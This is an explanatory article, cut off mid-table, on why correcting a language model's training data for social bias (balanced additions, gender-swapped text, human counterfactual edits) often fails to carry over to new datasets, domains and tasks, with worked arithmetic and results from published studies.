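# Why debiasing a language model's training data often fails to carry over to new datasets, domains and tasks

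## What data-level debiasing is and how its transfer is tested

Data-level debiasing is the attempt to reduce a language model's social bias by changing its training data. Developers add, remove, edit, reweight or relabel examples without changing the model's design or training procedure. For example, if a model treats the word "gay" as a sign of abuse because abusive comments in its training data often contain it, a better mix of comments should reduce that bias. This often works on the dataset that the developers corrected, but that doesn't show whether the improvement will last when somebody adapts the model to other text or tasks. This matters in practice because many organisations build on models that somebody else trained.

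### How a model gets from general text to a particular use

In pretraining, developers feed a model enormous amounts of varied text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts that text well. The resulting pretrained model has a broad command of language but is not specialised for any particular task. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

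Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on data for a particular task, such as a hundred thousand comments that people have marked as toxic or harmless. It takes far less computation than pretraining, but it also changes the model's weights, so patterns in the new data can overwrite what the model learned earlier. Researchers call what happens before fine-tuning upstream and what happens after it downstream.

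Prompting does not change a model's weights. The user describes the task in ordinary language, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model responds using what it has already learned, so there is no task dataset to correct. Today's chat models are pretrained, trained further in several rounds, and then prompted by the public. Most controlled experiments on debiasing, however, date from 2019 to 2023 and used BERT or RoBERTa, much smaller models that researchers normally fine-tuned for one task at a time.

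### Stereotypes, and two places to look for them

*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) defines social bias as unequal treatment or outcomes between social groups that arise from historical and structural differences in power. It defines a stereotype as a negative and generally fixed abstraction about a group, such as the association of "Muslim" with "terrorist". Much of the experimental work concerns associations between gender and occupation that seem milder, such as the assumption that a surgeon is a man.

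When that assumption appears in the pretrained model itself, it is an intrinsic bias. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) measured it with short template sentences that pair a pronoun with an occupation. The paper compared the probabilities RoBERTa assigned to "she is a surgeon" and "he is a surgeon", after adjusting for the model's general preference for one pronoun over the other. This test doesn't measure how the model treats job applicants.

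Extrinsic bias appears in the results of a task. The same researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa to identify people's occupations from online biographies, and the classifier recognised surgeons more often when the biography used "he" than "she". An employer who used such a classifier to search for candidates would overlook some of the women. The template test and the biography task measure different things, so a correction that improves one result may not change the other.

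### Measuring the gap in errors

Two measures of extrinsic bias recur throughout this literature. Both compare groups by how often a classifier makes a certain kind of error.

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that a classifier wrongly flags. With FP for harmless texts flagged and TN for harmless texts correctly left alone, the rate for group g and the gap between groups a and b are:

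FPR(g) = FP(g) / (FP(g) + TN(g))

FPR gap = FPR(a) − FPR(b)

Suppose a test set contains 200 harmless comments that mention Muslims and 1,000 that mention no religion. If the classifier flags 30 of the first set, a false positive rate (FPR) of 15%, and 50 of the second, an FPR of 5%, the FPR gap is 10 percentage points. The "group" may be the people a text mentions, as here, or the people who wrote it. For example, researchers compare tweets in African American English (AAE) with other tweets.

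The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with a given correct label that the classifier gets right. With TP for the cases recognised and FN for the cases missed:

TPR(g) = TP(g) / (TP(g) + FN(g))

TPR gap = TPR(a) − TPR(b)

If the classifier recognises 150 of 200 surgeons whose biographies use "he" (75%) and 60 of 100 whose biographies use "she" (60%), the TPR gap is 15 points. Some papers, including one by Steed and colleagues, divide the two rates instead of subtracting them, which would give a ratio of 0.8 here.

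A gap means little without the classifier's overall accuracy. A toxicity classifier that never flags anything has an FPR of zero for every group, so it has no gap, but it is useless. Both measures also depend on the threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a comment, so two studies can report different gaps for the same model.

### What developers change in the data

The main interventions are these:

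- Adding brings in new examples that show a group in contexts the dataset lacks, such as harmless comments that mention gay people.
- Swapping exchanges the group words in existing sentences, "he" for "she" or "king" for "queen"; when developers keep the originals and add the swapped copies, the method is gender-swap augmentation, which papers call counterfactual data augmentation (CDA).
- Filtering removes examples, either because they express a stereotype or because they mention a group at all.
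- Reweighting keeps every example but makes some count for more during training, according to how common their combination of label and group is.
- Relabelling changes the label and leaves the text alone, usually because annotator bias (a slant that comes from who the annotators are, what they believe or how someone instructed them) has distorted it.

People can also edit an example by hand, changing as few words as possible, so that its correct label flips. Researchers call the results counterfactually augmented data (CAD). "Human counterfactual edits" is a plainer name that also distinguishes them from automatic swaps.

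All of these methods depend on someone deciding which words or examples matter. Swapping needs a list of word pairs, and Gallegos and colleagues point out that such lists are short, that the paired words are often not equivalent, and that automatic swaps can produce false or ungrammatical sentences. Deleting group words altogether usually fails, as *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (2024) notes, because the text still contains proxies, which are other words or patterns that reveal the group. For example, a biography with every pronoun deleted may still contain the word "mother".

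Debiasing training data for one group can also make a model more biased about other groups, even before the model is applied to a new dataset, domain or task. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Zheng, Guerrerio and colleagues (2026) tried two kinds of filtering and one kind of swapping on Wikipedia text. They found that stereotype scores usually improved for the targeted group but sometimes got worse for others.

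### An early correction that worked

The best-known example of adding data comes from Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools for moderating online discussion. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that gave high toxicity scores to plainly harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The classifier was trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's Talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had labelled each comment as toxic or not, with toxic defined as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of the discussion.

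The problem came from the training data, where "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in a separate held-out test sample, then roughly 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005). A classifier that treated the word itself as evidence of toxicity would be right more often than not on such data. There were too few harmless uses for the classifier to learn a better rule.

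Dixon and colleagues started with a list of 51 identity terms and picked the ones that appeared disproportionately in toxic comments. They then added harmless text containing those terms until the toxic share of comments with each term matched the share in the whole dataset. They did this separately for short, medium and long comments, because toxic comments tend to be short and the classifier was sensitive to length. They took the new text from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless, and a check of 1,000 passages found that 99.5% were. They added 4,620 passages, equal to less than 4% of the original dataset.

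To measure the effect they generated 77,000 test sentences from templates, half of them toxic, by slotting each identity term into phrases like "I am a ___ person, ask me anything". Then they summed, over all terms t, the distance between the false positive rate for that term and the overall rate:

False positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR(t)|

The total fell 29%, from 74.13 for the original classifier to 52.94 for the corrected one. A control classifier trained with 4,620 randomly chosen article passages scored 77.72, so the improvement came from balancing the data and not from adding text. The team trained each version ten times, and the totals presumably add up all ten runs, since a single classifier could not score above 51 with 51 terms. If so, the average term was about 15 percentage points from the overall rate before the correction and about 10 after. General accuracy hardly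 changed. The chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one, which is the usual summary measure, went from 0.960 to 0.959.

This is good evidence that adding data can reduce a bias caused by a known imbalance. It is much weaker evidence about other settings, because the team checked accuracy on more Talk page comments and bias on artificial sentences built around its own list of terms. Two years later, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues assembled a large test set of real online comments, labeled for the identities they mention, and used it to look for subtler biases in public models (*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, 2019). *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five widely used commercial moderation services, found that they still rely heavily on identity terms. They flag harmless descriptions and counter-speech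 that mention Black, Jewish, gay or Muslim people, and they miss coded hate speech that names no group.

### Four changes a correction may have to survive

"Does it transfer?" is too vague a question to test, because a model can move in several ways.

The mildest test of transfer uses new examples from the same source, and a correction that fails it never really worked. Dixon and colleagues' held-back Talk page comments provide this kind of test. They come from the same website as the training comments, raters labeled them under the same instructions, and they have roughly the same mix of words and labels.

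A new dataset for the same task is a harder test, even if the text looks similar. Toxicity datasets differ partly because toxicity is rare. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) cites a figure of no more than 3% of tweets, so annotators given a random sample would spend most of their time on non-toxic text. Dataset builders therefore search for keywords or for topics that attract abuse, and each search method links different words to the toxic label. Definitions of toxicity and annotators also differ between platforms, so two teams trying to label the same thing can end up with different associations in their data.

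Domain shift is a change in the kind of text the model processes, for instance from Wikipedia editors' arguments to tweets or newspaper comments. The words people use for a group, the insults, the jokes and the typical message length all change. A list of 51 terms that covers one site may miss important terms on another.

Task shift changes what the model has to do. A developer might take a model trained to identify occupations from biographies and fine-tune it for coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. The same stereotype about surgeons could do harm in both tasks, but through different errors. The bias metric therefore has to change with the task, because a TPR gap on biographies doesn't directly measure bias in resolving pronouns.

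In practice, the dataset, domain and task often change together, because a new dataset usually comes from a new site and a new task nearly always needs a new dataset. An experiment that changes all three at once can show that a correction failed, but not which change caused the failure.

### The same term in two forums

An invented example shows why a new dataset alone can be enough. Take two large discussion forums and one identity term.

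| | Forum A | Forum B |
|---|---|---|
| Comments containing the term | 100 | 200 |
| Toxic comments among them | 60 | 90 |
| Toxic share of all comments | 10% | 15% |
| Harmless comments needed for balance | 500 | 400 |

The last row follows from the rule that Dixon and colleagues used. If t of the m comments containing the term are toxic, and the forum's overall toxic share is p, then balance requires n extra harmless comments such that t / (m + n) = p, which gives n = t / p − m. For forum A that is 60 / 0.10 − 100 = 500. For forum B it is 90 / 0.15 − 200 = 400. (Both forums are big enough that the additions barely change p.)

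Reweighting also depends on local counts. To balance forum A without new text, each of its 40 harmless comments with the term would have to count 13.5 times. Forum B has 110 such comments, and each would have to count about 4.6 times. Both the 500 comments and the weight of 13.5 depend on forum A's data rather than on the term itself.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on the balanced data from forum A, and a second company then fine-tunes that model on forum B's comments without balancing them. In forum B, 45% of the comments with the term are toxic, three times the forum's average. Giving comments with the term a higher toxicity score reduces errors on this data, so the model learns the association again during training.

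Two obvious shortcuts do not fully solve the second company's problem. If it adds the 500 harmless comments from forum A to its own data, the toxic share for the term drops to 90 in 700, about 13%. That is below forum B's average, so the classifier may treat the term as weak evidence that a comment is harmless and miss real abuse. If it instead trains on forum A's balanced data and forum B's raw data together, the term is toxic in 150 of 800 comments, or nearly 19%, which is still above the average of either forum.

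The arithmetic does not predict how strongly the association returns, which depends on how long the second round of training lasts, how much data there is, and how the first round changed the model's handling of the term. A model that has once learned to ignore a word may be slower to rely on it again.

### The claim under test

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, stated the pessimistic view as a testable claim. They wrote that existing techniques "act on biases particular to the given dataset, domain, or task", and that switching to a new one will "require new bias mitigation". They were referring both to data-level methods, such as Dixon and colleagues', and to methods that alter the training procedure.

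If they are right, each new use takes considerable work, because someone has to measure and correct the bias again. Jin and colleagues write that this re-mitigation can require a fairness measure suited to the new task, labels showing which group each text is about or comes from, and sometimes demographic data about users. Many people who fine-tune models have none of these.

A correction may weaken without vanishing when a model moves to new data, in which case a second correction would still help but would be less urgent. Jin and colleagues corrected a model once, fine-tuned it elsewhere, and found that the correction partly survived. To distinguish weakening from complete loss, a researcher needs to test at least three models on the new data. The first is corrected before the move. The second goes through the same training without the correction, because an extra round of fine-tuning can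 raise or lower bias by itself. The third is corrected directly on the new data and shows how much improvement was available. Transfer is the margin by which the first model outperforms the second, and any remaining gap between the first and third is the reason to correct again.

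## Gender-swapped training text

Gender-swap augmentation, which adds copies of the training text with the gendered words exchanged, is one of the most widely used corrections for gender bias. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) attributes its popularity to its simplicity. The method worked very well on the first task researchers tried, but later results have been much more mixed. The procedure is simple enough that the reasons are fairly clear.

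### The procedure

Two teams arrived at the method independently in 2018. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, gave it a formal definition. Let D be a training set of pairs (x, y), where x is a text and y is its correct label, and let c be a function that exchanges the gendered words in a text. The augmented training set is:

D ∪ { (c(x), y) : (x, y) in D }

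The label y stays the same in both versions. If the correct answer for a sentence about a doctor doesn't depend on whether the doctor is "he" or "she", a model that sees both versions with one answer has no reason to use the pronoun. In practice the work goes like this:

1. Compile a list of word pairs, such as he/she, king/queen and actor/actress. Lu and colleagues picked theirs by hand. The other team, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, asked crowd workers to rewrite gendered phrases for the opposite gender and turned the common edits into rules.
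2. Replace each listed word with its partner. "Her" needs special treatment because it corresponds to both "him" and "his", so the program first has to label each word's part of speech.
3. Decide what to do about names, since "Tom" followed by "she" looks wrong.
4. Either add the swapped copy to the original text or put it in the original's place.

The treatment of names matters a great deal. Lu and colleagues left a gendered word alone if it referred to a named person, so that "Queen Elizabeth" would not become "King Elizabeth". Zhao and colleagues replaced names with placeholders, so that "John went to his house" became "E1 went to her house". Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, pointed out a problem with leaving words for named people unchanged. Suppose a text describes Tom as a powerful executive and then calls him "he". The program skips the pronoun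 and adds an identical copy of the sentence, so the training set contains the link between "he" and "executive" twice.

Their alternative was to swap the names too. They took the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender from United States Social Security records and paired them by how common each name is and how strongly it is associated with one gender. Both criteria are necessary. If the program always turned James into a rare name like Sybil, Sybil would appear almost entirely in contexts written about men and become a new marker for them. The name pairs greatly extended a list that had held only 124 word pairs.

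Hall Maudslay and colleagues also preferred replacing text to adding it, because duplicated text doubles the amount of training and has unusual statistics (nearly every word occurs an even number of times, for instance). They swapped the gendered words in each document with a probability of one half and kept only one version. They made the swap across whole documents so that a person would not change gender halfway through.

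The sentence "her teacher was proud of her" swaps cleanly. The first "her" is possessive and becomes "his", while the second is an object and becomes "him". "Teacher" is not on the list, so it stays the same. The result, "his teacher was proud of him", is as natural as the original.

Swapping words from a list works less well on real biographies. In *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, Tokpo and Calders (2023) ran the word list with name pairs on a sentence about a woman named Memory who had a Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy. The result was "Memory received his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". Lu and colleagues' list pairs "bachelor" with "spinster" and "masters" with "mistresses", and a program that looks up words one at a time can't distinguish a degree from a marital status. In another biography, Laura became Anthony, who discovered his passion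 for programming after "teaching herself some Python", because the list did not include "himself" and "herself".

### The original success

Zhao and colleagues trained their systems for coreference resolution (matching pronouns to people) on OntoNotes 5.0, a standard collection of annotated English text. More than 80% of the people OntoNotes mentions with a gendered pronoun are male, and mentions of men are over twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title. A system trained on this text could easily learn to treat people with jobs as men.

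To measure the effect, the team wrote WinoBias, a test of 3,160 sentences about 40 occupations. Each sentence mentions two people by their jobs and then uses a pronoun for one of them. US labour statistics determine which pronoun fits the stereotype. Carpenters, for example, are 2% female and receptionists 90%.

The sentences come in two kinds. In the harder kind, a system needs knowledge of the world to work out whom the pronoun refers to. An invented example is "The carpenter hired the receptionist because she needed someone to answer the phones." "She" refers to the carpenter, but a biased system will link it to the receptionist. In the easier kind, grammar is enough, as in "The receptionist met the carpenter and then thanked her for the repairs." A system passes if it does equally well whether the right answer fits the stereotype or contradicts it.

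The table gives the F1 test scores of the best system of the time, a neural network, before and after the correction. F1 combines the share of the system's links that are correct with the share of all correct links that it finds.

| Sentences | Fits stereotype | Contradicts stereotype | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge, before | 74.9 | 47.7 | 27.2 |
| World knowledge, after | 62.4 | 60.3 | 2.1 |
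| Grammar, before | 88.6 | 77.3 | 11.3 |
| Grammar, after | 78.4 | 78.0 | 0.4 |

The gaps between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that go against it almost disappeared, and the score on ordinary OntoNotes text fell only from 67.2 to 66.5. On the world-knowledge sentences, the system lost about as much on the stereotypical half as it gained on the other half. On the grammar sentences, it gained almost nothing on the anti-stereotypical half, and the gap closed because it got ten points worse on the stereotypical half. The pronoun's gender had presumably been helping it there.

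Swapping also accounts for only part of the improvement. The correction combined placeholders for names, swapped text, and a repaired set of word embeddings. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that represent words. Developers compute them from a large body of other text, so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. On the development half of WinoBias, the world-knowledge gap fell from 26.6 to 21.3 with placeholders alone, to 5.9 with placeholders and swapped text, and to 1.1 with all three.

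Placeholders and swapping only cut the two gaps from 10.6 and 15.7 to 7.7 and 9.6 in an older system that relied on hand-designed features. That system also looked up nouns in an external table of gender counts, which swapping the training text did not change. Balancing the table as well reduced the gaps to 1.9 and 2.5. So even in the method's best-known success, some of the bias came from outside the task's own data, and correcting that data did not remove it.

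The correction still transferred in a sense, since it held up on WinoBias, which Zhao and colleagues describe as an out-of-domain test for systems trained on OntoNotes. The conditions were favourable because the task was the same, the swap rules covered the pronouns in the test, and nobody trained the system further in between.

Lu and colleagues got similar results with a different test. They filled sentence templates with occupations and measured how much a system's score changed when "he" became "she". Swapping cut this difference by 66% in one coreference system and 68% in another, with almost no loss of accuracy. In a small language model, swapping every listed word reduced the bias by 85%, but swapping all except those that refer to named people reduced it by only 46%. That fits Hall Maudslay and colleagues' worry about leaving such words alone. But the test also favours the full swap,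 because the same function swaps the training text and produces the test pairs. Lu and colleagues had expected the full swap to remove the bias for this reason.

In a side experiment, Lu and colleagues removed gender from the word embeddings instead of swapping text, then trained a coreference system and let training adjust the embeddings as usual. The bias fell by only 15%, and they concluded that the system had relearned during training what they had removed beforehand. Without swapped data, bias also grew steadily as a system got better at its task, because training on the uncorrected task data kept rewarding the stereotype.

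### The same swap on news and on Wikipedia

Hall Maudslay and colleagues applied the method to Wikipedia and the Gigaword collection of news articles, and computed word embeddings from each. They measured how strongly gendered words were associated with stereotyped topics, using an effect size where zero means no association.

On Gigaword, plain swapping halved the association of men with maths and women with art, from 1.32 to 0.67. On Wikipedia, the same list and procedure barely reduced it, from 1.64 to 1.58. A related test, of arts against sciences, improved on Gigaword (1.50 to 1.05) but got slightly worse on Wikipedia (1.51 to 1.66). A developer therefore can't assume that a list will work on new text because it worked on the old. This differs from a correction weakening when it is carried over to new data, since the team swapped each corpus separately.

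Their third test, of careers against family, represents gender by first names instead of pronouns. Plain swapping doesn't alter first names, because its word list leaves them out, and it had essentially no effect in either corpus (1.74 to 1.79 on Gigaword, 1.88 to 1.87 on Wikipedia). With name pairs and replacement, the Gigaword figure fell to 1.45, a modest improvement given that the intervention had added thousands of names.

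Using name pairs reduced indirect bias much more than plain swapping did. Indirect bias is an association between words that are not gendered themselves. For example, "football" and "business" may be close together because both often appear near words for men. Plain swapping left such clusters largely intact, but with name pairs, the words that had been most biased clustered by gender about half as strongly as before.

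### Swapping in pretrained models

In the early experiments, researchers swapped the data for one task or one set of embeddings. Once pretrained models became standard, researchers hoped that swapping the general training text would reduce bias in every later use. Webster, Wang and colleagues at Google studied the problem in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020). They found that models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how strongly they link professions to a gender, so accuracy is a poor guide to this kind of bias. General-purpose techniques weakened the links, each with different trade-offs. Later researchers adopted the paper's distinction between one-sided swapping, which trains a model only on the swapped sentences, and two-sided swapping, which also uses the originals.

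The broadest comparison is by Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques for Pre-trained Language Models*. They further pretrained four models on a tenth of English Wikipedia with two-sided swaps, separately for gender, race and religion. For religion, they swapped words such as "church", "mosque" and "synagogue".

They measured intrinsic bias in three ways. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) checks whether a model's internal representations of, for example, female words are closer to those of family words than to those of career words. A score of zero means no difference. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs measure how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to an alternative, so 50% means no preference. Both have well-documented flaws. The table shows each score before and after swapping.

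| Group and model | SEAT | StereoSet (%) | CrowS-Pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, BERT | 0.620 → 0.722 | 60.28 → 59.61 | 57.25 → 56.11 |
| Gender, ALBERT | 0.623 → 0.953 | 59.93 → 55.85 | 48.09 → 49.24 |
| Gender, RoBERTa | 0.940 → 0.880 | 66.32 → 64.43 | 60.15 → 56.32 |
| Gender, GPT-2 | 0.113 → 0.480 | 62.65 → 64.02 | 56.87 → 56.87 |
| Race, BERT | 0.620 → 0.569 | 57.03 → 56.73 | 62.33 → 56.70 |
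| Race, ALBERT | 0.552 → 0.534 | 57.51 → 53.15 | 62.52 → 45.44 |
| Race, RoBERTa | 0.307 → 0.322 | 61.67 → 60.95 | 63.57 → 63.76 |
| Race, GPT-2 | 0.448 → 0.139 | 58.90 → 57.31 | 59.69 → 60.66 |
| Religion, BERT | 0.492 → 0.339 | 59.70 → 58.37 | 62.86 → 60.00 |
| Religion, ALBERT | 0.431 → 0.309 | 60.32 → 58.70 | 60.00 → 46.67 |
| Religion, RoBERTa | 0.127 → 0.245 | 64.28 → 64.51 | 60.00 → 59.05 |
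| Religion, GPT-2 | 0.376 → 0.138 | 63.26 → 63.55 | 62.86 → 51.43 |

Scores on all three tests improved in only five of the twelve rows. GPT-2 did not improve on any of them for gender, and in the other six rows some scores improved while others did not. For gender, the SEAT score got worse in three of the four models, while the StereoSet score improved in three of the four. On BERT, StereoSet improved slightly and SEAT got worse, so a developer who ran only one of them would have reported a success or a failure depending on which they chose.

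Some of the apparent successes are doubtful too. StereoSet also measures how often a model prefers a meaningful sentence to a nonsensical one, and ALBERT's score on this measure fell from about 90% to between 76% and 79% after swapping. A model that picked sentences at random would get the ideal stereotype score of 50%, so ALBERT's stereotype score may have improved partly because it became a worse language model. The CrowS-Pairs religion results rest on only 105 examples, and BERT's improvement amounts to three of them.

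On SEAT, swapping worked better for race and religion than for gender, even though gender has the clearest word pairs. Scores improved in six of the eight rows for race and religion. This result is hard to interpret. The list for race contained only six sets of words, one of which was "black", "caucasian" and "asian". Applied literally, that set would also replace "black" where it doesn't refer to race, as in "black coffee".

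Swapping did little harm to the models' ability to learn other tasks. After fine-tuning on a standard collection of language tasks, BERT's average score went from 77.7 to 77.5 and GPT-2's rose from 73.0 to 74.2. Meade and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lets a model relearn whatever useful information the debiasing removed. If so, fine-tuning might also restore stereotypes, but the researchers did not measure bias in the results of those tasks.

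### Why the effect stops at the word list

Counts from a hypothetical set of 200 biographies, 100 of surgeons and 100 of nurses, explain much of this. Among the surgeons' biographies, 90 use "he" and 10 use "she"; among the nurses', 10 use "he" and 90 use "she". The word "sorority", which isn't on the swap list, appears in one surgeon's biography and nine nurses' biographies.

| | Surgeons | Nurses | Share who are nurses |
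|---|---|---|---|
| "She", original data | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| "She", after adding swapped copies | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| "Sorority", original data | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| "Sorority", after adding swapped copies | 2 | 18 | 90% |

Adding the gender-swapped copies makes the two words in a listed pair equally common under every label. An unlisted word's count doubles under every label, so the share of its texts with each label stays the same. The classifier can no longer use "she" to predict "nurse", but "sorority" is as predictive as before, and the classifier may give it more weight now that the easier clue is gone.

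Real text has many such proxies. *Intervention Lens* (Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues, 2024) exposes some of them by changing the gender in a model's internal representation of a biography and then converting the altered representation back into text. This doesn't require a word list, so the output shows what the model itself associates with gender. In one case, a male lawyer named Barry Wax, whose biography mentioned only legal representation on various issues, became a Ms. Wax who practised family law among other things. Across the dataset, biographies of men tended to get more words about professional life. Adding the rewritten biographies to the training data made occupation classifiers less biased, although rewrites that move women into family law also add a stereotype to that data.

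The contexts matter as well as the words. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, studied this mathematically, using product reviews instead of gender. In their hypothetical example, a classifier has to judge whether a review is helpful, regardless of whether the reviewer liked the product. Most reviews with a positive tone come from satisfied customers, so the person augmenting the data writes a matching negative version of each. But a sarcastic customer who hated the product may also sound positive. If satisfied, the same customer would have sounded neutral, and the augmented data doesn't include that neutral version.

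In symbols, let Γ(x) be the classifier's internal representation of a text x. The goal is that

Γ(x) = Γ(x′)

for every version x′ that the text might have had if the reviewer's opinion had been different. Augmentation enforces this only for the versions that somebody actually wrote. Mouli and colleagues proved that if the writer considers only the likeliest context, the resulting indifference is never stronger than the intended one and can be strictly weaker. Their remedy is to cover all the likely contexts, which is reasonable advice but hard to follow for a dataset that doesn't exist yet. A gender word list makes much the same bet, because it assumes that "she" has one counterpart and that everything else in the sentence would have stayed the same.

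Swapping gender is also easy in English. In Spanish, changing a tired doctor from male to female turns "el médico cansado" into "la médica cansada", which changes every word. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) notes that a program for inflected languages has to find and update every word that refers to the gendered person. For translation data, it must also make the same change in the matching sentence of the other language. As a rough substitute, the paper swapped the English sentences and translated them with an existing model. Meade and colleagues warn that many of the debiasing techniques they tested can't correct gender bias in languages like French.

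Gender swapping can still help on text similar to the data it was applied to. Problems arise when new text expresses gender through different words or in different contexts, or when someone fine-tunes the model on data with its own imbalance. After such fine-tuning, the model can learn to use even "she" as a clue again, as the earlier forum example suggests.

### Better swaps

Several teams have tried to repair the method by having a language model write the swapped text. Tokpo and Calders began with text swapped using a word list. One model flagged words that looked out of place, such as "Spinster" before "of Accountancy", and a second replaced them with something more plausible. A third discarded texts whose gender had not changed. Tokpo and Calders then trained a generator on the remaining pairs of original and corrected text to swap new text without a word list.

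The generator handled "herself" correctly and could rename people who were missing from the name list, but it also made new kinds of mistakes. When it turned a woman named Amy into a man named Frank, it changed one of her degrees from a bachelor's to a master's. Swapping words from the list would have produced "Spinster of Nursing", which is absurd but easy to spot. The false master's degree reads fluently and could teach a classifier that men have better qualifications.

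The generator's improvement over word lists on fairness measures was small and inconsistent. Tokpo and Calders skewed two datasets to create a strong gender bias. In occupation prediction from biographies, the TPR gap was 10.5 percentage points without correction, 4.5 with the word list and name pairs, and 4.3 with the generator. In toxicity detection on Jigsaw's comment data, the word list did better, with an FPR gap of 12.6 points against the generator's 16.1. The generator was trained on Wikipedia, so it did carry over to new kinds of text. But Tokpo and Calders trained and tested each debiased classifier on the same dataset, so their results can't show whether the debiasing would carry over to another.

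A year later, *FairFlow* (Tokpo and Calders, 2024) automated the word list as well. The user supplies a single pair, such as "she" and "he". A classifier then searches a body of text for other words that carry the same distinction, and a second network produces a partner for each. The resulting list paired "himself" with "herself", "sorority" with "fraternity", and "Jesus" with "Mary".

Automation made the word list easier to make, but it did not make the classifiers fairer than the ordinary list did. On biographies, the TPR gap fell from 13.3 points to 5.7 with the automatic list and 5.5 with the ordinary one. A hand-made list combined with the error correction did best, at 4.4. The study's third dataset, of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, had no measurable gap until ordinary swapping introduced one of 3 points. Here too, the study tested each classifier only on examples from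 its own dataset, and all of the experiments dealt with two genders in English. Tokpo and Calders also tried ChatGPT, which wrote good swaps without special training but tended to skip the names of public figures. Grammatical errors were probably always the easier part of the problem, and larger models have mostly eliminated them.

The most recent attempt to improve gender swapping was tested on later tasks. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent the loss of fluency that ordinary swapping can cause. They swapped the gendered words in a collection of news commentary, then had Llama 3, a larger model, rewrite each sentence with more context. They discarded the 30% of rewritten sentences that were most ambiguous to the smaller target model and fine-tuned that model on the rest.

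The richer text largely preserved BERT's preference for meaningful sentences. Its score for this fell from 79.9 to 78.7, compared with 68.4 after ordinary swapping. BERT's StereoSet bias score, where 50 is ideal, went from 59.95 to 58.55 with ordinary swapping and to 57.75 with the richer text. Ordinary swapping also improved GPT-2's StereoSet score in this study, from 63.2 to 57.3, whereas Meade and colleagues had seen it get worse with the same model and benchmark. The two studies used different training text and trained for different lengths of time, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

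Parihar and colleagues then measured bias in the debiased BERT and GPT-2 after fine-tuning them on three further tasks: predicting occupations from biographies, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and rating how similar two sentences are. Neither of the earlier repairs had been tested on a change of both dataset and task after the correction. For BERT, the richer text beat ordinary swapping on sentence similarity but only matched it on the other two tasks. For GPT-2, it matched ordinary swapping on all three. The richer text preserved the models' fluency, but after further fine-tuning it made little difference to their gender bias.

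## Human-edited counterfactual examples for sexism and hate speech

Human counterfactual edits change an example's label, so a model learns which words matter, unlike gender-swap augmentation, which keeps the label and teaches the model that the swapped word shouldn't matter. Training on these edits made sexism and hate speech classifiers more accurate on new kinds of text, as researchers expected, but it usually also made them flag more harmless posts that mention women or minorities.

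### How an edit flips a label

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) introduced the method in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, using film reviews from IMDb. They paid crowd workers to turn positive reviews negative and negative reviews positive. Each revised review had to fit its new label and stay coherent, without any unnecessary changes. In one case, a reviewer complained of "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave 3 stars out of 10. The worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8, and left the rest of the passage unchanged.

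The argument for the method depends on the words that editors leave unchanged. Reviews that contain "horror" tend to be negative, so a classifier learns to associate the word with negative sentiment, although it only names a genre. Suppose 100 training reviews contain "horror" and 80 of them are negative. Editors reverse the sentiment of each review but keep the word, which adds 80 positive reviews and 20 negative ones. "Horror" now appears in 100 reviews of each kind, so it no longer predicts sentiment. An advantage over gender swapping is that nobody has to list such words in advance.

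Words like "worst", meanwhile, stay mostly in the negative reviews. A classifier that relies on them should do better on other subjects. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that most consumer products don't belong to a film genre, but "excellent" and "awful" mean the same thing for any product. They tested this on a simple classifier trained on film reviews by replacing some of the words with noise. When they replaced the words that people had marked as reasons for the label, accuracy fell by about 11% on film reviews and 29% on Yelp's reviews of businesses. When they replaced all the other words instead, accuracy fell by about 10% on film reviews but rose by 1.5% on Yelp, so those words had apparently been useful only for judging films.

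### Sentiment improved, but textual inference did not

The edits worked well for sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton fine-tuned BERT on 3,400 reviews, either all original or half original and half edited. The table gives the percentage of test texts each version classified correctly.

| Test text | Original reviews only | Original and edited reviews |
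|---|---|---|
| IMDb films | 90.2 | 88.5 |
| Amazon products | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Twitter | 79.3 | 82.9 |
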